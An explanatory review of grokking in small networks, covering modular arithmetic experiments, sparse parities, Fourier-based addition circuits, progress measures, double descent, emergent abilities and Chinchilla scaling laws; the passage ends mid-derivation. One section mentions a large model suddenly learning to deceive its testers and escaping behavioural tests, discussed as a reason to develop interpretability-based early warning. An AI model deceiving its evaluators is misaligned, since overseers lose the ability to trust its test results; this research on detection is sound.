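# Grokking and what small models can tell us about sudden capability gains and scaling

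## What grokking, emergent abilities and scaling laws are

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples early, does no better than chance on other examples for a long time afterwards, and then learns to solve those too. It is also called delayed generalisation. Researchers at OpenAI described it in a January 2022 paper and took the word from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) counted 241 articles that cite the original paper and use the term in their title or abstract.

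Much of the interest in grokking comes from what it might explain about larger models. Some language models have shown abilities that smaller versions lacked, but researchers can't retrain a very large model hundreds of times to find out why. This makes it tempting to study a small network that shows a comparable jump in ability and can be trained on a single graphics processor.

### Loss, accuracy and weights

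A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Before training, researchers split the available examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a held-out set (also called the validation or test set), which they use only to check the result. Generalisation means getting held-out examples right. Memorisation means fitting the training examples in a way that doesn't help with any others.

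Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Loss is the number that training is designed to reduce. For the tasks discussed here, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. On a task with 97 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has an accuracy of about 1% and a loss of ln 97, or about 4.6. If training raises the probability of the right answer to 0.3 while some wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, the loss on that example falls to 1.2, but the answer still counts as wrong. Loss can therefore improve steadily while accuracy stays the same. Loss can also rise above the level of blind guessing, because a confident wrong answer gives a higher loss than an even spread.

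Training runs in steps. At each step, an update rule called the optimiser takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Grokking experiments typically run for thousands of epochs on a few thousand examples. In pretraining, the main training stage of a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text collection, and it processes most of that text only once.

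The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Weight decay is a pressure towards smaller weights. In its textbook form the quantity that training reduces becomes

loss + λ × (weight norm)²

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. A network under weight decay pays for large weights even after it has fitted every training example, so training continues to change it when the loss alone would give almost no reason to.

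### The founding experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to fill in missing entries in tables of binary operations, which are rules that turn two inputs into one output. Their best-known case is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps round at 97, as the hours on a clock do at 12. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, one divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. There are 97 possible values of x and 96 of y, which can't be zero, so the table has 9,312 entries. The researchers trained the network on a random half of these and held out the rest.

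Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to mark 5 as larger than 4 or next to 6. The network could learn about a symbol only from the equations containing it, much as in a Sudoku. Subtraction modulo 96 and division modulo 97 among the non-zero numbers have the same table with the symbols renamed. The networks needed about the same amount of data to learn each, which confirms that they had little besides the equations to go on.

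The network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters, not counting its symbol tables. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely rose above chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At the team's usual batch size of 512, one pass through the training examples takes about ten steps, so the network had fitted them after about 100 passes and made about 100,000 passes in all. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

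Power and colleagues set up this famous run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They switched weight decay off and raised the limit on training to ten times its usual length, whereas most of their other runs used strong weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. The thousandfold delay is therefore an extreme case. The climb was also slow. It took up roughly nine-tenths of the run, but looks sudden in the published figure because the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

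The delay between fitting the training set and generalising depends heavily on the amount of data. The team measured this on another table, the composition of permutations of five objects, which has 120 symbols and 14,400 entries. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point, or 144 equations, added 40 to 50% to the median time the network needed to reach 99% validation accuracy. Compounded over five points, that makes training five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With ample data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together, so the long delay occurs when the training set is near the smallest size from which the network can generalise.

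On the permutation table, weight decay more than halved the minimum number of examples needed for generalisation, compared with most of the other interventions the team tried. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten for generalisation to happen.

For some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. It only memorised the training examples. Operations in which the order of the inputs does not matter tended to need less data than similar operations in which it does. The team also replaced some training answers with wrong ones. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy every time, and up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation. A network of this size can evidently memorise far more than the task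 requires, so it remains unclear why it ever generalises. Later work established what the successful networks compute by recovering an explicit algorithm for modular addition from their weights.

Bertolotti and Cazzola describe the typical course of grokking as a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase. They also note that some researchers find weight decay necessary for generalisation, while others find it only helpful. The 2022 division run generalised without weight decay, which suggests that it is not strictly necessary.

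The division experiment is a toy model, a setting in which researchers make the network, the data or both far simpler than in practical systems so that they can study them completely. Here they know the correct rule and the exact accuracy of both random guessing and perfect performance. They can also write out the whole table, which they could not do for English.

### Double descent

The rise and second fall of validation loss in the division run resemble an older finding called double descent. According to textbook statistics, a model's error on held-out data falls and then rises as the model becomes more flexible, because it starts to fit random quirks of its training set. In double descent, the error then falls again.

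Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, produced double descent with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label and trained versions of the network at many widths for up to 4,000 epochs. Test error peaked at the widths where the network could only just fit every training label, then fell again for wider networks. They explain this informally. At that threshold, effectively only one setting of the weights fits the data, and forcing it to fit the wrong labels destroys the model's overall structure. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training can find one that still works on new images.

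Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern when they held the network fixed and varied the length of training. Test error fell, rose around the time the network began to fit all its training labels, and then fell again. They described both cases with a single quantity, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Widening the network or training it for longer increases this quantity.

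It is less clear whether grokking is a case of double descent. Power and colleagues suspected that it was not, because the recovery came tens of thousands of epochs after the network had fitted its data and because accuracy, unlike loss, did not appear to worsen before it recovered. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, repeated the division run and found a dip in accuracy when they plotted it on a logarithmic scale. Early in training, the network learns the easy fact that zero divided by anything is zero, which lifts validation accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy on the remaining held-out entries then drops below chance, probably because each answer occurs only once in a row of the table, so an answer memorised from one training entry must be wrong for the other entries in that row.

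That removes one of the two reasons for separating grokking from double descent, leaving the length of the delay. The two also differ in label noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), double descent over training time appeared when 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, but not when all were correct. The division run, by contrast, trained only on correct equations.

### Emergent abilities

The sudden gains that people most want to explain occur across language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and are well above chance after it.

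Arithmetic is the simplest case Wei and colleagues give. The test mixed addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers, and each prompt included a couple of solved examples. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 models scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so at every size below 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the model family and its training data, and Wei and colleagues warned against treating it as a fixed property of the ability. GPT-3 managed addition and subtraction with four or five digits only at 175 billion parameters.

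Some researchers have described sudden capability gains as phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as water freezing, that gets sharper as the system gets larger. In machine learning, people often use the term for any rapid change, and a graph with results for only a few model sizes cannot show this sharpening.

The same paper includes an early caution that a test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can hide gradual progress. On six tasks with apparent jumps, the cross-entropy loss was already improving among models that scored near chance. The definition is still used, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers dispute whether the suddenness is real or a product of the scoring.

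### Scaling laws

Against these jumps stands a regularity. The loss of a language model in pretraining falls smoothly as the model, its data and the computation spent on it grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

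L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. The term in N is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the term in D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Both terms shrink as power laws, so multiplying N by ten always divides its term by the same factor.

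Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants by refitting the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours of a published graph. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, these values give a loss of 2.30 at 700 million parameters, 2.07 at 7 billion and 1.97 at 70 billion. Each tenfold increase in size divides the size penalty by about 2.2, so the formula predicts no jump at any size.

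Hoffmann's team trained the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla using the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on exam questions in 57 subjects. The resulting working rule, about 20 training tokens per parameter, has held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the rule held whichever interpretation they used.

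A formula that helps divide a budget may still predict the loss of a much larger model poorly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs to be predicted. The formula also doesn't explain why loss should follow a power law, and it predicts only the average loss over all text, which doesn't show whether a model can add three-digit numbers.

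### Jumps over training time and jumps over model size

Grokking and emergent abilities both produce a curve that lies flat and then rises, but the horizontal axes measure different things.

| Phenomenon | Horizontal axis | What happens | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Training steps of one network | Held-out accuracy rises long after training accuracy is near 100% | Division modulo 97 (Power and colleagues) |
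| Double descent over time | Training epochs of one network | Held-out error falls, rises and falls again | ResNet18 with 15% wrong labels (Nakkiran and colleagues) |
| Double descent over size | Width of separately trained networks | Held-out error falls, rises and falls again | The same networks, compared by width (Nakkiran and colleagues) |
| Emergent ability | Size or training computation of separately trained models | Task score leaves the level of chance | Arithmetic in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters (Wei and colleagues) |
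| Scaling law | Parameters and training tokens of separately trained models | Loss falls smoothly | Chinchilla and its smaller relatives (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*) |

Each point on a graph of emergent abilities represents a separate model at the end of its training. When performance jumps between two neighbouring points, the larger model could have learned the ability gradually or all at once, at any stage of its training. Grokking, by contrast, happens during the training of one network of fixed size, so a record of it does not show what a network ten times larger would do.

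The cases also differ in whether the training data is repeated. The mark of grokking is a perfect score on examples the network has seen many times, alongside a chance score on examples it has not seen. When a language model reads each passage only once, every batch is new, so the training loss already measures performance on unseen text, and the ordinary pretraining loss curve cannot show such a gap.

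To argue from grokking to emergent abilities, then, one needs a reason to think that training time and model size are interchangeable. Davies and colleagues proposed one. In their account a network acquires several patterns at different speeds: a quick heuristic that generalises, a fairly quick one that merely overfits, and a slow one that generalises well and eventually prevails. The share of training examples that pattern i gets right at time t follows an S-shaped curve,

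p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i (t − b_i)))

where γ_i is the pattern's ceiling, α_i its speed and b_i the midpoint of its rise. Changing only the ceilings of the heuristic and of the slow pattern turns a curve that looks like double descent into one that looks like grokking. They then conjectured that model size can play the part of time. To test this they trained transformers of many widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the networks could fit the training set, and fell again, with accuracy on held-out entries arriving late. They called this model-wise grokking.

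The experiment is suggestive, but the apparent effect of size may be an effect of training time. Larger networks tend to learn more per step, so after a fixed number of steps they are at a later stage of the same process. The account of pattern speeds also leaves the main question unanswered, because it assumes that the pattern that generalises is the slow one without explaining why.

### Three views of the small laboratory

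Researchers disagree about how much experiments on networks of this kind can explain sudden gains and smooth scaling in large language models. One view is that grokking is a small but faithful model of sudden capability gains, in which researchers can watch an ability form before it shows up in test scores. Opponents of this view regard grokking as an artefact of poor tuning that disappears in a good training set-up, and so think it has little bearing on carefully tuned models. A third view is that researchers can use toy models to find mechanisms to test in large networks, but not to forecast when, or at what size, a new ability will appear.

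## The case that grokking is a small model of sudden capability gains

Some researchers see grokking as a faithful small model of sudden capability gains. They argue that a network's abilities may jump after a long period of steady change in its weights that doesn't show up in loss or accuracy, and that researchers can find and measure this change in a network small enough to analyze completely. If large models learn in the same way, an ability that seems to appear suddenly would follow measurable changes inside the model.

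*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof that scoring can hide gradual progress on any benchmark with a pass mark. Grokking is harder to explain this way. Test loss has no pass mark, but in grokking it also stays high for thousands of steps before it drops, so something besides the scoring must be hiding the progress.

### Hidden progress on sparse parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain hidden progress using a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a random string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and its label is the product of k particular bits. The network has to work out which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right one. Finding it is hard because a guess with two of the three bits right agrees with the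 labels half the time, the same as a guess with none right, so checking a wrong guess doesn't show how close it is.

The team trained 15 configurations of small networks on puzzles of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered, and gave them new random examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every puzzle size within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of attempts. In almost all configurations, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell quickly. In two configurations with polynomial neurons, it fell steadily from the start.

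Barak and colleagues found several things that don't fit a natural explanation for the plateau, which is that the network searches at random until it finds the right bits. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million trial runs no network finished far ahead of the typical time. When they restarted a network from the same initial weights with different random examples, it finished at nearly the same time, so the timing depended mostly on the starting weights. Widening the network should speed up a random search, as adding searchers would, but it stopped helping beyond a certain width.

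Their own explanation starts from the gradient, which determines how the optimiser changes each weight. In an example with five input bits, the label is the parity of the first two, and a single neuron starts with every weight set to 1. The neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise, and training pushes its output to agree with the label. Averaged over all 32 possible inputs, the first step raises the weights on the two relevant bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. One neuron can't compute the parity, so its error doesn't reveal any progress, but the weights have already begun to separate the relevant bits from the others. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these changes a Fourier gap. It shrinks as the puzzle grows, so the network needs more examples to distinguish it from noise.

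They also proved that gradual growth can produce a plateau followed by a sharp drop. Their proof uses an idealised network that splits the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. With k = 3, the relevant weight in each block grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all the weights start at 1, the three relevant ones stay equal, and each follows

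w(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

Suppose each block has 100 bits. The 99 irrelevant weights stay at 1, and their bits act as noise. Two-thirds of the way to t = 1, the relevant weight has only tripled and the network still gets more than 49% of inputs wrong. In the remaining third, the weight passes 99 and outweighs all the other bits in its block combined, so the network makes no errors. The weight grows faster and faster but never jumps. As the blocks get larger, the share of training time that the network spends near 50% error approaches 100%.

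For ordinary networks, the team tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance changed gradually throughout the plateau and distinguished networks learning a parity from networks training on noise. They used the term "progress measure" for a quantity that is computed from the network's weights and predicts the time to success.

### How a small transformer adds

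Barak and colleagues found their measure through theory, while Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found theirs by reverse-engineering a trained network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a network's weights into a computation that people can follow.

Their task was modular addition with P = 113. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network was a one-layer transformer with a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons in the feed-forward block. Training used a weight decay of λ = 1 and ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

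The method Nanda and colleagues recovered from the weights treats addition as rotation. The network first places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, which they call a frequency, it represents a by the pair cos(2πka/P) and sin(2πka/P), and does the same for b. This step needs no arithmetic, because the network can store a pair of values for each of the 113 symbols.

It then combines the two positions, using the standard identities

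cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

to find the position of a + b. The wrapping comes free, since a sum larger than P just goes round the circle again. Multiplication is the difficult part for a network built mostly out of weighted sums, and here the attention heads and the neurons carry it out between them.

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

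cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, up to a multiple of P.

A smaller clock makes this easier to follow. Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which wraps round to 1. At frequency 1, the network would represent 3 as (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 as (−0.22, −0.97). The identities turn these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1 on the circle. The scores for the seven candidate answers are:

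| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, 1, but the next-highest answers score 0.62. Each frequency gives its higher scores to different wrong answers, so when the network adds all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

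With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency separates the answers much less clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores distinguishes it from the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nobody had designed this method or steered the network towards it, and Nanda learned of it only by examining the weights.

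### Evidence that the network uses this method

People can see patterns in weights that play no part in what the network does, so the team checked their account in four ways.

They looked for periodic patterns throughout the network. The table that represents the input numbers had appreciable strength at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. A network that did not use waves would be expected to show all 56 frequencies at roughly similar strength.

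Next they examined the weights that turn neuron activity into scores for the answers. If their account was right, these weights should consist of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The ten patterns reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The predicted sines and cosines of a + b also explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the signals that the neurons sent along these ten directions.

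In the third check, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's activity.

The last check, editing the network, is the most convincing because it tests what the network depends on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the network's other computations were slightly harmful. Blocking the ten directions and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from blind guessing among 113 answers.

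The result holds beyond one training run. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, each with three or four frequencies that differed from run to run. The team then varied the number of layers, the modulus and the share of pairs used for training, and every network that had weight decay and generalised used some version of the method. Other researchers later found a second algorithm in networks trained on the same task.

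### What happens during the plateau

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they defined two progress measures of how much of it was present in saved copies from each stage of training.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when researchers keep only the five key frequencies and a constant in its scores. It measures how well the network would do using only the rotation method.

Conversely, to calculate excluded loss, researchers remove the five key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread across all the frequencies, so removing a few does little damage if the network has memorised the pairs, but raises the loss much more if it gets the answers by rotation. A rising excluded loss therefore shows that the network is relying more on rotation, even for pairs it had already memorised.

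The two measures, together with the size of the weights, divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High | Rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls sharply |

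During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network replaced one way of answering the training questions with another while still answering them correctly. Someone watching only the training and test loss would have seen no sign of the change. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier account of the same run, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) called it surprising that a network could move between two such different solutions without getting worse on the way.

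Test loss stays high during this phase because the memorised part of the network is still active. On pairs it has never seen, that part adds large, meaningless scores that drown out the correct answer. When the team kept only the five key frequencies, the partly trained network became more accurate, so it could generalise before it had removed the noise. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised part, since the finished circuit can give the same answers with smaller weights. The test loss falls only at this point, so the visible jump comes after the network has formed the circuit responsible for it.

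This evidence counts against an early theory of grokking, Beren Millidge's 2022 suggestion that a network wanders at random among the parameter settings that fit its training data until it reaches one that generalises. A random walk would not produce thousands of epochs of measurable movement towards the final solution.

The hidden progress was not perfectly even, however. The restricted loss curve bends when grokking begins, and Nanda and Lieberum describe the circuit itself as developing rapidly between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, with test loss dropping slightly later. Excluded loss is better evidence of early progress, since it climbs smoothly from soon after memorisation. The sudden drop in test loss seems to have two causes that overlap in time. The circuit improves faster as it nears completion, and the memorised answers that were masking it disappear.

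A more serious problem is that the five key frequencies are known only from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 of a first run. As a partial remedy, Nanda and colleagues calculate excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. This gives broadly similar curves without requiring anyone to know which frequencies the network will use, though they must still know that it will use frequencies. *Two Speeds of Learning* uses measures that need no analysis of the task, and reports that they reveal hidden progress on sparse parities, modular addition and the composition of group elements, such as permutations. These measures reveal less about what the network is computing. Nanda and colleagues concede that even with a good measure, they can't predict when the jump will come.

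### Scarce data and the delay

Grokking is best known for the long delay between memorising and generalising. This delay is also the feature least likely to occur in language models, which see most of their training text only once. The strongest argument for applying grokking results to language models depends on separating the delay from the sudden drop in loss.

Nanda and colleagues separated the delay in generalisation from the sharp drop in loss by changing the amount of training data. With 30% to 50% of the pairs for P = 113, their networks grokked, and took longer to do so with less data. With 10% or 20%, the networks had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 60% or more, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still stayed high at first and then fell steeply together. Nanda and Lieberum show the same pattern in a run with 95% of the pairs.

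Changing the modulus had a similar effect, because it changes the number of pairs. At P = 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, and the network generalised immediately. At P = 53, 30% is about 840 pairs, and the network did not generalise until the team raised the weight decay from 1 to 5.

They then tried three other tasks, each with and without a limit on the data. One was adding five-digit numbers. There are ten billion possible pairs, so a network trained on a constant supply of new random sums almost never gets the same one twice. Its training and test losses were the same, and they fell in a series of steps as it learned to produce each of the six digits of the answer. When the team trained the network on the same 700 sums repeatedly, it grokked.

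In another task, the network read a random sequence in which one stretch occurred twice, and had to predict the second occurrence. In the third, it had to pick out the only number in a list that was 10 or higher. On both tasks, the network showed a sharp drop with no train-test gap when the examples were always new, and grokked when it had only 512 examples to learn from. Barak and colleagues had seen the same contrast with sparse parities. Their networks showed a plateau and then a sudden drop on fresh examples, but grokked when trained with weight decay on a small fixed sample.

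Nanda and Lieberum conclude that grokking needs three things: a task that the network would learn suddenly anyway, too little data, and some pressure towards simpler solutions. Scarce data makes memorisation possible, so the network memorises first. The pressure towards simplicity, usually from weight decay, then pushes it towards the rule. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks without this pressure did not grok, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. The 2022 division run, however, grokked without weight decay.

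On this account, grokking is an ordinary rapid improvement that scarce data makes easier to see. With plentiful data, a network's training and test loss fall together, but with repeated training on a small data set, test loss falls later than training loss. The rapid improvement could carry over to language models even if the delay does not.

### Why the improvement might be sudden in large models too

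The repeated-sequence task is the closest link between these small networks and real language models. Nanda and Lieberum chose it because it should require an induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a name such as "Dursley" has already appeared and its first token appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and predicts the same one.

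In this circuit, one attention head labels each token with the token before it, and a second head uses those labels to find where to copy from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how the circuit forms in language models during a narrow window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Anthropic studied. In the same window, those models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the overall loss showed only a small bump.

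Nanda and Lieberum suggest that a circuit like this forms suddenly because its parts depend on each other. Each head is of little use without the other, so at first improving either one barely lowers the loss, and both receive only weak gradients. As one head improves, the other becomes more useful, and the gradients on both grow. The three relevant weights in Barak and colleagues' idealised network behave the same way, because each grows at a rate set by the other two.

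This explanation has to account for how such a circuit gets started. In the repeated-sequence task, the circuit can't have developed only from a simpler part that was already useful by itself, as a complicated organ can in evolution. The tokens are random, so knowing the previous token doesn't help predict the next one unless the second head can use that information. Nanda and colleagues think it more likely that an untrained network contains faint, accidental versions of many circuits and that training strengthens the useful ones. There is some evidence for this in modular addition, where the researcher Eric Michaud found that a network's starting representation of the numbers was already roughly circular when viewed along the directions that would later form a circle.

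Nanda and Lieberum label this part of their account as speculation. They had fully worked out only the modular addition network, and they had not confirmed that the network trained on repeated sequences contains the kind of induction head they describe. Barak and colleagues' proof covers the idealised network, and their analysis of more ordinary networks leaves out many of the settings in which they observed the same behaviour. The evidence that small networks often improve suddenly on simple tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

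### What the laboratory could be used for

This view matters in practice because, if most circuits form rapidly, a large model could acquire a dangerous ability, such as deceiving its testers, with little warning in its behaviour. Nanda and Lieberum point out that regular testing during training catches deception only if the model first tries to deceive and does it badly. Measuring the circuit as it forms might give earlier warning. They add that an ability as broad as deception may draw on many circuits and so could still develop gradually.

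Nanda and colleagues describe several ways researchers might extend progress measures to large models. If interpretability researchers learn to explain most of what a large model does, they can repeat the modular addition analysis directly. If they can explain only fragments, studying small models could help them recognise those fragments and decide what to track. Nanda and colleagues consider this fairly plausible, and cite work on induction heads as an example. If neither approach works, researchers could use small, fully understood networks to test measures that don't depend on the task, then apply those measures to large models without having to understand how the models work.

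Nanda makes modest claims for grokking. In the 2022 article, he and Lieberum ask whether grokking is relevant to large models and answer "Probably not", because such models rarely see the same data twice. They did expect circuits to form suddenly in large models too. In a later review of the work, Nanda said that its main value was to prove that people can recover a non-trivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He found the algorithm and the explanation of grokking much less interesting.

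He also thought that people overrated the results. He called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" that appears only when the settings are just right, because a network given slightly more data generalises at once and one given slightly less only memorises. His techniques were specific to modular addition and of little use on real models. He still saw grokking as a hint that individual circuits form suddenly, but wanted far more evidence from real models. Even if circuits do form suddenly, he doubted that a model would suddenly grok something like true reasoning, which is more likely to be a mixture of many circuits that form at different times.

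Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely shown that a progress measure can track a mechanism as it forms. They also point to similar sequences outside grokking. In language models that learn by filling in missing words, attention patterns that follow the grammar of a sentence emerged before scores on a grammar test improved. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge had plateaued, before it improved rapidly. These cases are the best support for the view beyond toy tasks, because they show internal changes before changes in behaviour in networks that learn from language or factual text.

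The same review finds no study showing that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining, where the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data all differ. It also notes that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers studied a finished network, worked out what to measure, and then found the signal in copies saved before the jump.

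## The case that grokking is an artefact of poorly tuned training

Nanda thought grokking was fragile but still worth studying. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope at first found the 2022 paper very exciting, but in 2023 he argued that this fragility was a reason to give grokking much less attention. He had come to see it as a minor artefact of optimisation, no more central to how deep learning generalises than an ordinary image classifier is.

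He argues that grokking occurs only when the training set-up is bad enough that the network begins by memorising, but includes some weak regularisation (a pressure against overfitting, such as weight decay) that eventually corrects this. With a better set-up, the network would generalise from the start. Whoever trains a very advanced AI system will presumably use a good set-up, so findings about grokking need not apply to it.

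Pope also disliked the name, because "grokking" implies insight and he worried that readers would credit the network with it. He suggested "eventual recovery from overfitting", and one of his readers preferred "delayed generalisation". The complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect what the experiments found.

### Four outcomes of training

Some of Pope's evidence came from *Towards Understanding Grokking*, a 2022 study by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues of how training settings affect the delay. They trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9, without wrapping round. The training set contained 45 of the 55 possible sums, counting a + b and b + a as the same sum. One part of the network stored an adjustable position on a line for each number. The other part, the decoder, took the sum of two positions and predicted the answer.

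The researchers gave the two parts separate learning rates, varied those rates and the decoder's weight decay, and counted the steps the network took to reach 90% accuracy on the training sums and on the held-out sums. They sorted the results into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Learned | Learned without a long delay |
| Grokking | Learned | Learned much later |
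| Memorisation | Learned | Not learned |
| Confusion | Not learned | Not learned |

When the decoder learned fast and the positions moved slowly, the network memorised, because the decoder could fit the training sums before the positions became ordered. The best results came when the positions moved somewhat faster than the decoder learned. On maps of weight decay against the decoder's learning rate, the grokking region lay between the regions of comprehension and memorisation, both for addition and for permutations of three objects. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that grokking is an undesirable result of badly chosen settings.

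They then trained a transformer on addition modulo 53. Weight decay on the decoder made it generalise much sooner. With enough dropout, it generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay vanished. Pope considered this the key result because it showed that different settings could avoid grokking altogether.

### Weight norm and the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explained the delay through the weight norm. They held the norm at a series of fixed values by rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test loss reached at each. Plotted against the norm, training loss forms an L, high for small weights and near zero once the weights are large enough to fit the data. Test loss forms a U, with its minimum near an intermediate norm w_c.

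A network that starts well above w_c soon finds a nearby way to fit its training examples. From then on the training loss gives it almost no reason to change, and only weight decay continues to act. The norm shrinks as

w(t) = w₀ e^(−γt)

where w₀ is the starting norm, γ is the strength of the weight decay and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The network generalises when w(t) reaches w_c, which takes

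t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

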